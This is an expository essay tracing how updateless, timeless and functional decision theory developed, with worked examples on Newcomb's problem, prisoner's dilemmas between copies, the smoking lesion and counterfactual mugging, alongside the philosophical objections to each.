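Dai was also reading academic decision theory. In April, *decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002) had recommended Barton Lipman's work on agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know, and a paper in which the physicist David Deutsch derives the practical content of quantum probabilities from decision theory. Dai started from Lipman's idea and James Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* in "a framework for multiverse decision theory", which Timelines dates to August 11, 2002.

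To test a strategy *a* in this framework, you assume that every observer-moment you might be follows *a*. You then ask what would happen if one of them switched to another strategy *a′* while all the others stayed with *a*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of switching is

EU(a′) = Σₛ Σₘ Σ꜀ P(s) × P(m | s) × P(c | s) × u(s′, m′)

Here *s* is a description of the whole multiverse, *m* is an observer-moment you might be if *s* is true, and *c* is a hypothesis about the effects of a switch. The pair (s′, m′) is the multiverse and the observer-moment that would result. The strategy *a* is an equilibrium if no *a′* has a higher expected utility than *a*.

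The framework lets different observer-moments have different utility functions, so it can represent the selfish instance that caused difficulty for the oracle's procedure. Dai also noted that raising the probability of being at a given observer-moment, and lowering the utility there to compensate, leaves every decision unchanged. He concluded that nobody can say what these probabilities should be without also specifying the utilities. This is the same trade-off as in the coin bet, where a probability of 2/3 with one payout gives the same price as a probability of 1/2 with two.

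The descriptions *s* may be false or even inconsistent. Dai allowed this because, if the multiverse consists of all logically consistent universes, someone who knew every logical truth would have nothing left to decide. An agent therefore has to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot prove. Computer scientists do this when they bet on whether P equals NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly. Dai knew of no method for doing it optimally, and UDT 1.0 leaves this task to its mathematical intuition module.

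The equilibrium test gives different results from the oracle's procedure. Suppose that two copies share their winnings and receive $10 if both press button 1, $5 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The oracle would compare $10 with $5 and press button 1. In the 2002 framework, pressing button 1 is an equilibrium, but so is pressing button 2, because a copy that switches alone reduces the winnings from $5 to nothing. The results differ more sharply in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies who each care only about their own payoff. With the payoffs given earlier, only mutual defection passes the test, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

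It is therefore reasonable to call the August 2002 framework causal. It holds the other observer-moments fixed, and Dai wrote that its term P(c | s) was where "all the causality stuff goes". His later recollections fit this reading. In a comment under a 2020 LessWrong post, Dai said he had learned decision theory from Joyce's book, uncritically accepted its conclusion that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and then had to find complicated ways to make his own theory agree. In 2026 he added that he had also not thought to question the conventional view that defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is rational.

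But the 2002 message does not mention Newcomb's problem. In it, Dai justifies using equilibria by saying that you don't know which observer-moment you are, and that the ones you might be can have different utilities. The recollections may add a further motive, but they are weak evidence about the oracle post of February 2001, in which all instances change their answers together, contrary to standard CDT. In the π example of June 2002, Dai even wrote that by guessing one way he would certainly "cause" two copies of himself to have the better experience. CDT would not treat that choice as causal, because one copy's guess has no physical effect on the other's.

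Dai probably didn't notice the tension because, as he said in 2020, he was focused on anthropic reasoning. In a coin bet, the other copies are more people whose winnings might count, and there is no need to consider whether one could exploit another. If he had applied the 2001 procedure to a prisoner's dilemma between copies, with both payoffs counting, it would have recommended cooperation, for a total payoff of 4 instead of 2.

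### A mathematical structure that makes decisions

Dai later called the March 2006 message *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006) a proto-UDT. The message addressed whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, and suggested considering the question from the position of a decision maker who is itself a piece of mathematics. Ideally, such an agent would identify the structure that corresponds to its current observer-moment and find the larger structures that contain it. It would then decide which of these larger structures it cares about, deduce what each of its options would entail in each of them, and choose the option whose consequences it prefers overall.

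Dai thought this ideal would still hold if physical existence differed from mathematical existence. An agent might decide to care only about physically real structures, but it would have no obvious way to tell which of the structures containing it are real. Even if it could tell, Dai saw no reason it would have to ignore the others.

The 2006 procedure has no equilibrium test. The agent deduces the consequences of an option in every structure it cares about, then ranks the whole set of consequences. This is closer to the oracle than to the 2002 framework, but it uses mathematical deduction instead of simulation. Dai did not say that two occurrences of the agent in the same structure take the same option. That is a natural reading if the agent *is* the mathematical structure, but the 2001 post is much more explicit about it.

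Brent Meeker, another list member, objected that Dai seemed to put the agent both inside the structure and outside it, where it cares about things and makes decisions. Dai answered, "I am a mathematical structure that cares and makes decision." Such a structure can't simply deduce what it will decide and can find out only by deciding. To show this, Dai imagined a method for predicting one's own decisions. Someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite. If the method predicts "left", the AI goes right, so the prediction is false.

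This argument shows only that no such method works for every agent. It does not rule out a particular agent proving what it will do, which is how the problem of the $5 and $10 bills arises. It also does not rule out someone else predicting the AI, as long as the AI never sees the prediction.

The argument also bears on an objection that Mallah had raised against the oracle in 2001. He wrote that, by Gödel's theorem, the oracle could never exactly model a system containing itself. He also wrote that sufficiently perfect simulations would contain conscious thoughts, so someone who only wanted to know whether to buy one can of vegetables or two might create a peculiar multiverse. Dai replied that he had not meant the oracle to be realistic and that its builders could program it to ignore the thoughts inside its own computations, but he did not respond to the point about Gödel.

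Part of that difficulty is easy to solve, because the oracle supposes each possible answer in turn and so does not need to predict its own. When its simulation reaches an instance of itself that is about to answer, the oracle can insert the supposed answer and continue. But it still has to recognize its instances, and a world may contain other machines that are simulating the oracle. Dai had asked only for approximate consequences, which Mallah welcomed, but neither said how good the approximation had to be.

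Bruno Marchal, who had his own theory of how physics emerges from computation, raised a related problem with the 2006 procedure. He thought an agent could not identify its first-person experience with a definite mathematical structure, and could only guess which structure matched a third-person description of itself. Infinitely many larger structures would then contain the one it guessed. He accepted the procedure as an ideal, with these provisos. Dai himself had said that each step might be impossible for natural human beings.

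The messages of 2001 to 2006 also leave out predictors that are not copies of the decision maker. The oracle searches the worlds for instances of itself. A psychologist who forecasts your choice from a questionnaire does not run an instance of you, so the search would miss the forecast even if it depends on how you make decisions. The 2006 procedure could in principle include the psychologist, since a complete deduction of what an option entails might cover other people's predictions, but Dai did not discuss such a case.

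Dai also had no general treatment of instances with different observations. The people in the coin bet are subjectively indistinguishable, and the 2006 agent identifies itself with its current observer-moment, so an instance that has seen something else would be a different structure. The π example avoids the problem because "guess the digit you see" describes one strategy for both copies who see 0 and copies who see 1. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai separates the agent's source code S from a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, so two instances can run the same S on different X.

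## Newcomb's problem: Yudkowsky's idea of choosing an algorithm's output

The psychologist with the questionnaire is a weak version of the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, a reliable predictor puts the million in box B if she expects you to take only that box, leaves it empty otherwise, and then goes away.

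| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what is in box B. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

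An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction. Let *r* be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same for both choices. The conditional expectations are then:

One-boxing: 1,000,000*r*

Two-boxing: 1,000*r* + 1,001,000(1 − *r*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*

One-boxing has the higher expected value if 2,000,000*r* is more than 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, *r*, only has to be above 50.05%, slightly better than a coin flip. If she is right 99% of the time, as *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) supposes, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

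### One computation, two results

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends taking one box without treating every correlation as a reason to act. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) starts the argument with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't done the multiplication. Someone trustworthy tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each a probability of 50%. The probability that *both* screens will show 669,186 is also 50%, whereas it would be 25% if the screens were independent.

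The causal graphs developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects, have trouble representing two calculators that perform the same multiplication. Such a graph implies that once you know the complete physical state of both calculators, you can learn nothing more about one screen by looking at the other. Yet seeing one screen does let you work out what is on the other. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The node represents our uncertainty about the result, which behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, though he did not mean that the number physically changes the screens.

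A decision can also be the result of a computation that runs in two places. Suppose Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, and fills box B only if the copy takes one box. The original Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The graph has these arrows:

- from Andy's state at 7 a.m. to the copy's choice and the original's choice
- from the output of Andy's decision computation to both choices
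- from the copy's choice to the contents of box B
- from the original's choice and the contents of box B to Andy's winnings

To find out what would happen if a node had a different value, you perform "surgery" on the graph by deleting the arrows into that node, setting its value and recalculating everything downstream. A CDT agent does this to the original's choice at 8 a.m., which leaves the copy's choice and the box as they were. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), Andy performs the surgery on the output of the computation. If he sets it to "one box", the copy takes one box, box B is full and Andy gets $1,000,000. If he sets it to "both boxes", he gets only $1,000, so he takes one box.

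Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule roughly as follows:

Choose the *A* that maximizes Σₒ U(*o*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *o* | rest of universe)

The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", and surgery on the graph determines the probability of such a statement. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* illustrates how ordinary deduction can go wrong if used instead of surgery. Suppose an agent knows that it always picks the best option, and one of its options is worth 7. If it imagines picking an option worth 6, it might infer that this option is worth at least 7. Surgery prevents this inference by deleting the equation that makes the choice depend on the options' values.

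The predictor can predict Andy's choice without running an exact copy of his computation. As a schoolboy, Gauss knew the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time, and a predictor might find a similar shortcut to Andy's answer. She might also simulate Andy in rooms of every color except green, find that 999 in 1,000 of the simulated Andys take one box, and predict that the real Andy will do the same in his green room. For such cases, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and assigns the arrow a probability. He calls this "somewhat ad-hoc", because Pearl's graphs were not designed to represent relations between mathematical statements.

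### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The same graph works for a prisoner's dilemma between two copies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation in place of a full box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem.

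A CDT agent defects to gain an extra $1,000. A TDT agent uses a graph in which one computation has arrows to both players' choices, so it compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates, even if it doesn't care about the copy. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had earlier defended such cooperation, which he called "superrationality", arguing that equally rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion. The argument is simple here because one node determines both choices, but two differently written programs may not share such a node.

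### Correlations that give no reason to act

Nozick favored taking both boxes but was not certain. He asked one-boxers to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases in which an act is merely a sign of something bad, such as petting a kitten in the parasite example. The best-known of these cases, the smoking lesion, is set in an imaginary world where a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% risk, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and survival $1,000,000.

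If smoking were a perfect sign of the lesion, the conditional expectations would be $11,000 for smoking and $990,000 for refraining, as in Newcomb's problem. A simple EDT agent therefore refrains, which costs it $1,000 and does not make it healthier. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain.

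A TDT agent takes one box and smokes. It smokes because, in its graph, the computation has an arrow to the act of smoking but none to the cancer. If the risk of cancer is *p*, smoking is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000 and refraining is worth 1,000,000(1 − *p*). As evidence that the two graphs should differ, Yudkowsky argues that even a CDT agent would treat the two problems differently in advance. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examined it, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but it would have no reason to bind itself to not smoking. This answers Nozick's question, although a causal theorist can reply that it only shows the value of binding oneself *before* the prediction.

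The lesion case also has problems. Ellery Eells's defense of EDT is that someone who notices a craving for cigarettes already has the bad news, and refraining adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case badly confused and prefer one from Soares's earlier work with Fallenstein. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. If you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will not pay, she sends you a letter asking for $1,000.

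Once you have the letter, paying is proof that you have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying doesn't remove termites. If the probability of termites is 10%, an agent that pays when it gets a letter loses an average of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900, while an agent that refuses loses an average of $100,000. CDT and TDT agents both refuse.

The psychologist's questionnaire is harder to classify. If she predicts your choice from your age and occupation, her forecast resembles the lesion. If she asks how you reason about problems like this one and works out where that reasoning leads, she is closer to modeling your computation. TDT recommends different choices in the two cases, but it has no general rule for telling them apart.

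### From hints to a paper, 2009 and 2010

Yudkowsky had the theory for some time before he published it. Dai recalled in 2026 that Yudkowsky was holding it back to test other people's research ability. Yudkowsky hinted on LessWrong that it involved Newcomb's problem and cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and asked staff at his organization, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), to work it out. According to Dai, none of them came very close before Dai posted UDT in August 2009. That post combined a guess at Yudkowsky's idea with Dai's own ideas and others from LessWrong, mainly Nesov's.

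Dai then asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said earlier that TDT was mostly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of known computations), when doing so would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered that month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting points from which a well-prepared reader could reconstruct the theory. He claimed the theory would solve 95% of the problems of this type that he had seen in the literature, but admitted he could not yet say how to draw the graph when computations depend on one another, are correlated to an uncertain degree, or reason about each other without exact simulation.

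The 2010 paper does not close these gaps. Yudkowsky wrote that "ask a human mathematician" would do for the moment as a way to assign probabilities to the results of computations. TDT still conditions on what the agent has observed, so a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

### The boxes are already full or empty

The main objection to one-boxing is that the money is already in box B or it isn't. Suppose the box has no back and a friend can see inside. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she knows that you will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes.

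Yudkowsky replies that this comparison changes your act but keeps the prediction fixed. If the prediction came from an exact copy of you, the comparison requires imagining that one computation has two different outputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. In their view, the $1,000 argument gives CDT no independent support because it already assumes CDT's way of imagining alternatives.

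Yudkowsky also thinks that a CDT agent treats itself as an odd exception. Bob, a causal theorist, has watched a thousand games and can reliably infer what is in box B from what each player takes. When he plays, he treats his own choice as unrelated to what is in the box. Suppose he knows that box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and he can press a third button that takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full. The bet returns $500 if he is right. He values it at 0.63 × 500 − 100 = $215, but the predictor has foreseen that he will take both boxes and has left box B empty, so he loses $100. Bob can avoid this by working out his own choice first and concluding that box B is empty. If he then considered one-boxing as an experiment, he would have to change his estimate again.

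The reply about inconsistent outputs is strongest when the predictor uses an exact copy. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, an agent can take both boxes and find the million without contradiction. A TDT agent also imagines impossible outputs, since its computation has only one output. Yudkowsky accepted this but argued that a TDT agent does not yet know which of its imagined outputs are impossible, whereas a CDT agent facing an exact copy can see the contradiction immediately.

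Causal theorists' second answer is that the predictor rewards irrational people, as she might reward people for believing that the sky is green. Soares responds in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* that the predictor pays for an act, whatever reasoning led to it. A problem that paid agents for following a particular decision theory would be unfair, and one could construct such a problem against any theory.

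### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea further in 2017 as functional decision theory (FDT). It is a successor to TDT and a generalization of UDT, according to a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. In simplified notation, where V is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed and "do" stands for surgery on a graph, the rules are:

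CDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(V | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

An FDT agent sets the output of its decision function, as a TDT agent does, but it does not condition on its observation *x*. The observation only determines which of the function's outputs the agent is setting. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but they use this simpler one in their examples.

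The difference matters in a variant from *Good and Real* (2006) by Gary Drescher, whom Yudkowsky and Soares credit as a precursor. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B if she expects you to take only that box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent takes one. With a 99% accurate predictor, and assuming that the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the values are:

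Take one box on seeing a full box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes on seeing a full box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Academic decision theorists had said little about FDT in public when *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* appeared. One exception was *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) by Schwarz, who had refereed the 2017 paper for a journal. Schwarz points out that among people looking at a full box, those who take both boxes do better. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz agrees that this frequency would matter to an engineer designing an agent, but thinks it is irrelevant to someone who can already see the million. He acknowledges that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

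Schwarz's own counterexample is about having children. You know that a child would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose, using invented numbers, that your life is worth 100 without a child, 60 with one, and 0 if you never exist. If the probability that your father used FDT is 0.5, the output "no child" is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the output "child" is worth 60. An FDT agent therefore has the child, although it already exists and would be better off without one. The result is strange, but it has the same structure as taking one box when you can see the million. It is also not obvious that CDT does better, since a CDT father in the same position would have had no child to benefit.

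The best case for FDT may be the problem that gives *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. Death predicts perfectly whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and traveling to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent wants to leave whenever it expects to stay, and to stay whenever it expects to leave. The CDT agent is then offered, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. Using the coin to pick a city gives a 50% chance of survival, so it is worth about $499,500. But the CDT agent evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of its choice, so it acts as if it already had at least an even chance of surviving without the coin, and it turns the coin down and dies. The CDT agent does worse than an FDT agent facing the same choice, so Schwarz's point about different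 starting positions does not apply.

Schwarz's more technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that FDT, like UDT, has to suppose a false mathematical statement, and in ordinary logic anything follows from one. One could derive that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square. Soares replies that any deterministic agent has to consider acts it will not perform, so the question is which impossibilities to imagine. That is a fair point against CDT, but it does not provide a method for working out what would follow from the false statement. Schwarz also asks whether we may keep FDT's outputs for all other problems the same when we suppose a different output for one. The FDT formula leaves this to the graph, which someone has to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct such graphs from observation and experiment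 is perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

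## Counterfactual mugging: Nesov's case for ignoring what the coin showed

FDT takes from UDT the rule that an agent should not condition on what it has observed. One of the cases behind that rule, from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), appeared five months before UDT 1.0. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Omega now comes to you, explains all this, and tells you that the coin landed tails. You will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

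Before the toss, a person who would pay when asked has an expected gain of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. A person who would refuse gets nothing however the coin lands.

| | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay when asked** | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates is in the right-hand column. It now gives heads a probability of zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the calculation and it keeps its $100. Yet before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to commit to paying. Nesov says it might have done so by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega. But the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it's too late to sign anything.

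Whether heads would have brought you $10,000 therefore depends only on how you reason when Omega asks. If you judge each act by what it can still achieve, you will refuse, and Omega will have predicted that. If you judge the policy "pay when asked" by its expected value across heads and tails, you will pay. Nesov leaves readers to decide whether paying counts as winning, but suggests in the comments that people who want the benefits of commitment can "compute your decisions on the spot, in a reflectively consistent fashion". An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its own way of making decisions.

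### Dynamic inconsistency

Wanting beforehand to commit to paying, and then refusing when asked, is dynamically inconsistent. LessWrong's reference page on UDT describes a more familiar case, in which a person values a reward in proportion to its size divided by the delay. This person values $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks equally. When the first payment is a year away, the extra week hardly matters and they clearly prefer the $200. Half a week before the first payment is due, they prefer the $100 (100/0.5 = 200, against 200/1.5 = 133). A person who discounts future rewards at a constant rate avoids this reversal.

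A constant rate does not help against Omega, because there the agent's information changes. The agent's decision theory determines when it changes its mind. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a simulation. As LessWrong explains, a CDT agent that can commit itself before the scan will commit to paying, because the commitment affects what Omega finds. After the scan it will refuse, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed, because it can no longer affect the simulation. An EDT agent is willing to commit until it learns the result, provided it regards its decision as strong evidence about the simulation. Once it knows that the coin landed tails, it refuses too.

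### Why TDT refuses

Choosing the output of a computation, as TDT agents do, is enough to win the million in Newcomb's problem. But Omega's prediction affects your money only if the coin landed heads, and a TDT agent has already ruled that out. To benefit from the link between its answer and Omega's prediction, it would also have to keep counting the heads world:

| Value of paying, compared with refusing | Coin known to be tails | Heads and tails each weighted 1/2 |
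|---|---|---|
| **Count only what the physical act causes** | −$100 | −$50 |
| **Count everything that depends on the algorithm's output** | −$100 | +$4,950 |

Yudkowsky conceded this in July 2009, using a version with $1,000 and $1,000,000. He was sure that paying was right, but wrote, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." It seemed to him that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know. He could not say formally how a decision in one state of knowledge should determine a decision in another.

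In the same post, Yudkowsky listed Parfit's hitchhiker as a similar problem that he thought TDT did solve. You are dying in a desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are going to pay him $100 when you get there. A CDT agent knows that it will have no reason to pay once it is in town, so it cannot honestly promise to, and the driver leaves. A hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver foresaw the payment, so the benefit occurs in the same world as the cost, whereas a person who pays Omega never gets the $10,000. Even so, a hitchhiker who fully updated on having reached town would find no more reason to pay than a CDT agent does, so it isn't obvious that TDT handles this case without some limit on updating.

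A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have used UDT to solve one of his open problems. It was still unclear what TDT implied. A reply in *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* (2010) calls TDT underspecified and reports Nesov's claim that one could set it up by hand to pay, which others doubted. The same discussion describes counterfactual mugging as a fairly good argument for preferring UDT to TDT. Dai's August 2009 post turned the game into a short program, in which UDT 1.0 pays if its answer makes the right prediction sufficiently more likely.

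### The objection from the losing world

The obvious objection to paying is that you know you have lost. Omega is honest and has told you that the coin landed tails, so you would give up $100 for nothing. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) frames this objection in terms of probability. The calculation that favors paying gives each side a probability of 0.5. Where does the 0.5 come from if you already know how the coin landed?

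In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of the universe. This rules out defending payment by saying that the coin landed heads in other branches, where your successors are $10,000 richer. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, defends paying on the grounds that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes, and that a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. The game is then equivalent to one in which you are in two places, answering the question in one and determining the payout in the other. With a deterministic coin, this defense has to include worlds that physics never produces. Dai was willing to include them because he thought a general decision theory should by default allow for every mathematical structure existing, but many people who accept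 quantum branches would not agree.

Another reply is that you should still update, but you don't know how the coin landed. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you as you hear its request, you might be the simulation, in which case the real coin landed heads and your answer determines whether the real you gets $10,000. LessWrong notes that CDT and EDT agents who take this possibility seriously can end up paying. But this reasoning is an unreliable substitute for UDT. Suppose Omega asks for $101 after tails and pays only $100 after heads, so that paying loses 50 cents on average. If Omega runs one simulation after heads, you might think it equally likely that you are the simulation or the real person, and you correctly value paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. If it runs two, you might give yourself a 2/3 chance of being a simulation and value paying at about +$33, although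 the second simulation adds nothing to anyone's winnings. Dai's coin bet with copies exposed the same double counting. The reply is also useless if Omega can predict you without running a conscious simulation.

A symmetrical version of the game seems to favor paying more decisively, but it doesn't settle the original case. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays makes $9,900 for certain, and someone who never pays gets nothing. If you reason the same way on both sides, your decision to pay is linked to a prediction that earns you $10,000 in the actual world. A person can accept that reason for paying and still refuse Omega in Nesov's game, where the payer loses $100 in the actual world and gains nothing there.

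### Commitment and self-modification

Most replies in favor of paying appeal to what you would have wanted beforehand. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines Omega arriving after heads and apologizing: it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that this situation was as likely as being asked for $100, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another reader replies that the two situations are no longer equally likely, since the coin has been tossed and "I'm on the 'losing' side".

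In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, an agent that can rewrite its own code and expects to meet many problems like this one will change itself into an agent that pays. He regarded explicit commitments as a wasteful second-best, and an agent's need for them as a sign that its decision theory is not reflectively consistent. Dai drew a similar conclusion for an AI's designer in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The coin has not been tossed when the designer writes the code, so a program that pays has the higher expected utility.

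These arguments show that being a payer is useful, at least for someone who can still influence the prediction. They are weaker as arguments that someone already facing Omega should pay. A CDT agent that Omega scanned yesterday would not rewrite itself today to pay, because rewriting can't change the scan. Any agent that updates on the coin's result has no reason to rewrite itself after seeing tails. So self-modification leads an agent to pay only if it happens early enough.

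A disposition that is rational to acquire also isn't always rational to act on. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who is threatened by an armed robber and takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that the robber's threats no longer work. Taking the drug is rational, but the crazy things he does under its influence are still crazy. A defender of paying can reply that the man's protection doesn't depend on any particular crazy act, whereas Omega's response depends on whether you would pay. Nobody can be a payer in the relevant sense and then refuse. That is a good answer to someone who hopes to have the disposition without the cost. But a person who refuses Omega need not hope for that. After tails, they no longer want to have been a payer, because they know what it would have cost them. Showing that they are irrational requires the further premise that gains in a world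 they know to be unreal still count, which the arguments from commitment assume.

Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the prior probability of meeting other predictors. In the same comments, a reader invented "No-mega", which asks for nothing and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An updating agent could ignore No-mega once it had met Omega, but an updateless agent can't, because its answer to Omega still determines what it would have received from No-mega. Nesov replied that his problem stipulates Omega's presence. That is a fair way to isolate the issue, but it leaves open which prior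 an updateless agent should use in real life.

### Earlier work on plans and binding

Philosophers were already debating whether a rational agent should follow a plan that no longer looks best. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003; published in *Mind* in 2004) includes a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. He offers them to Eve one at a time, first half the apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, because one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. She therefore takes them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop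 after the first hundred, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and colleagues did not blame decision theory for this. In their view, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objected that this amounts to saying that Eve would have been fine in a different situation. If no decision rule could save an agent that is unable to bind itself, one could not hold the result against any particular rule. But some rules do save it. Meacham constructed one, "cohesive decision theory", which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do. In simplified notation, it selects the strategy S, a complete plan for every decision problem, that maximizes

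Σ_w C₀(w if S) × u₀(w)

Here *w* is a possible world, and C₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial degrees of belief and utilities. The agent then performs the act that S prescribes for its present situation. If C₀ gives heads and tails equal probability and Omega's prediction depends on the strategy, the best strategy includes paying $100 after tails.

Meacham says that David Gauthier's 1994 work and earlier books by Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen offer similar rules. On those theories, Eve must stop at some point if she has planned or committed beforehand to stop there. In Nesov's game, someone who hears of Omega's offer only after the toss has made no such plan. Meacham's rule needs no earlier plan, foresight or willpower, which makes it the closer precursor of UDT. However, it does not treat the agent as an algorithm that may be running in several places, and the "if" in its formula can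 be read causally or evidentially.

In a footnote, Meacham responds to the objection that agents should do what seems reasonable given their current beliefs rather than their initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current beliefs, the objection is circular. He thinks we should judge a decision rule by whether its recommendations are intuitively correct. That position is consistent, but it gives little help with counterfactual mugging, because people's intuitions about the case differ.

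It also leaves the choice of C₀ open. An agent's actual first beliefs seem an arbitrary standard, so Meacham prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence at all, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. An updateless agent faces the same choice, which becomes harder if Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π. If the agent's prior contains all of mathematics, it gives the outcome that didn't occur a probability of zero, and the agent refuses to pay. To pay, the agent would need a prior that is uncertain about some mathematics it now knows. Dai says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that it is unclear how to make this kind of updatelessness about logic work.

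### Updatelessness as a commitment

In online discussions in 2025 and 2026, some people suggested presenting updateless choice as a theory of commitment, separate from the theory of rational acts. On this view, you should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. You might then hand Omega $100 while admitting that it does you no good, much as people get up early because they told themselves the night before that they would. This drops the most counterintuitive claim, that paying is in your interest after the coin lands tails, but keeps nearly all of the practical advice.

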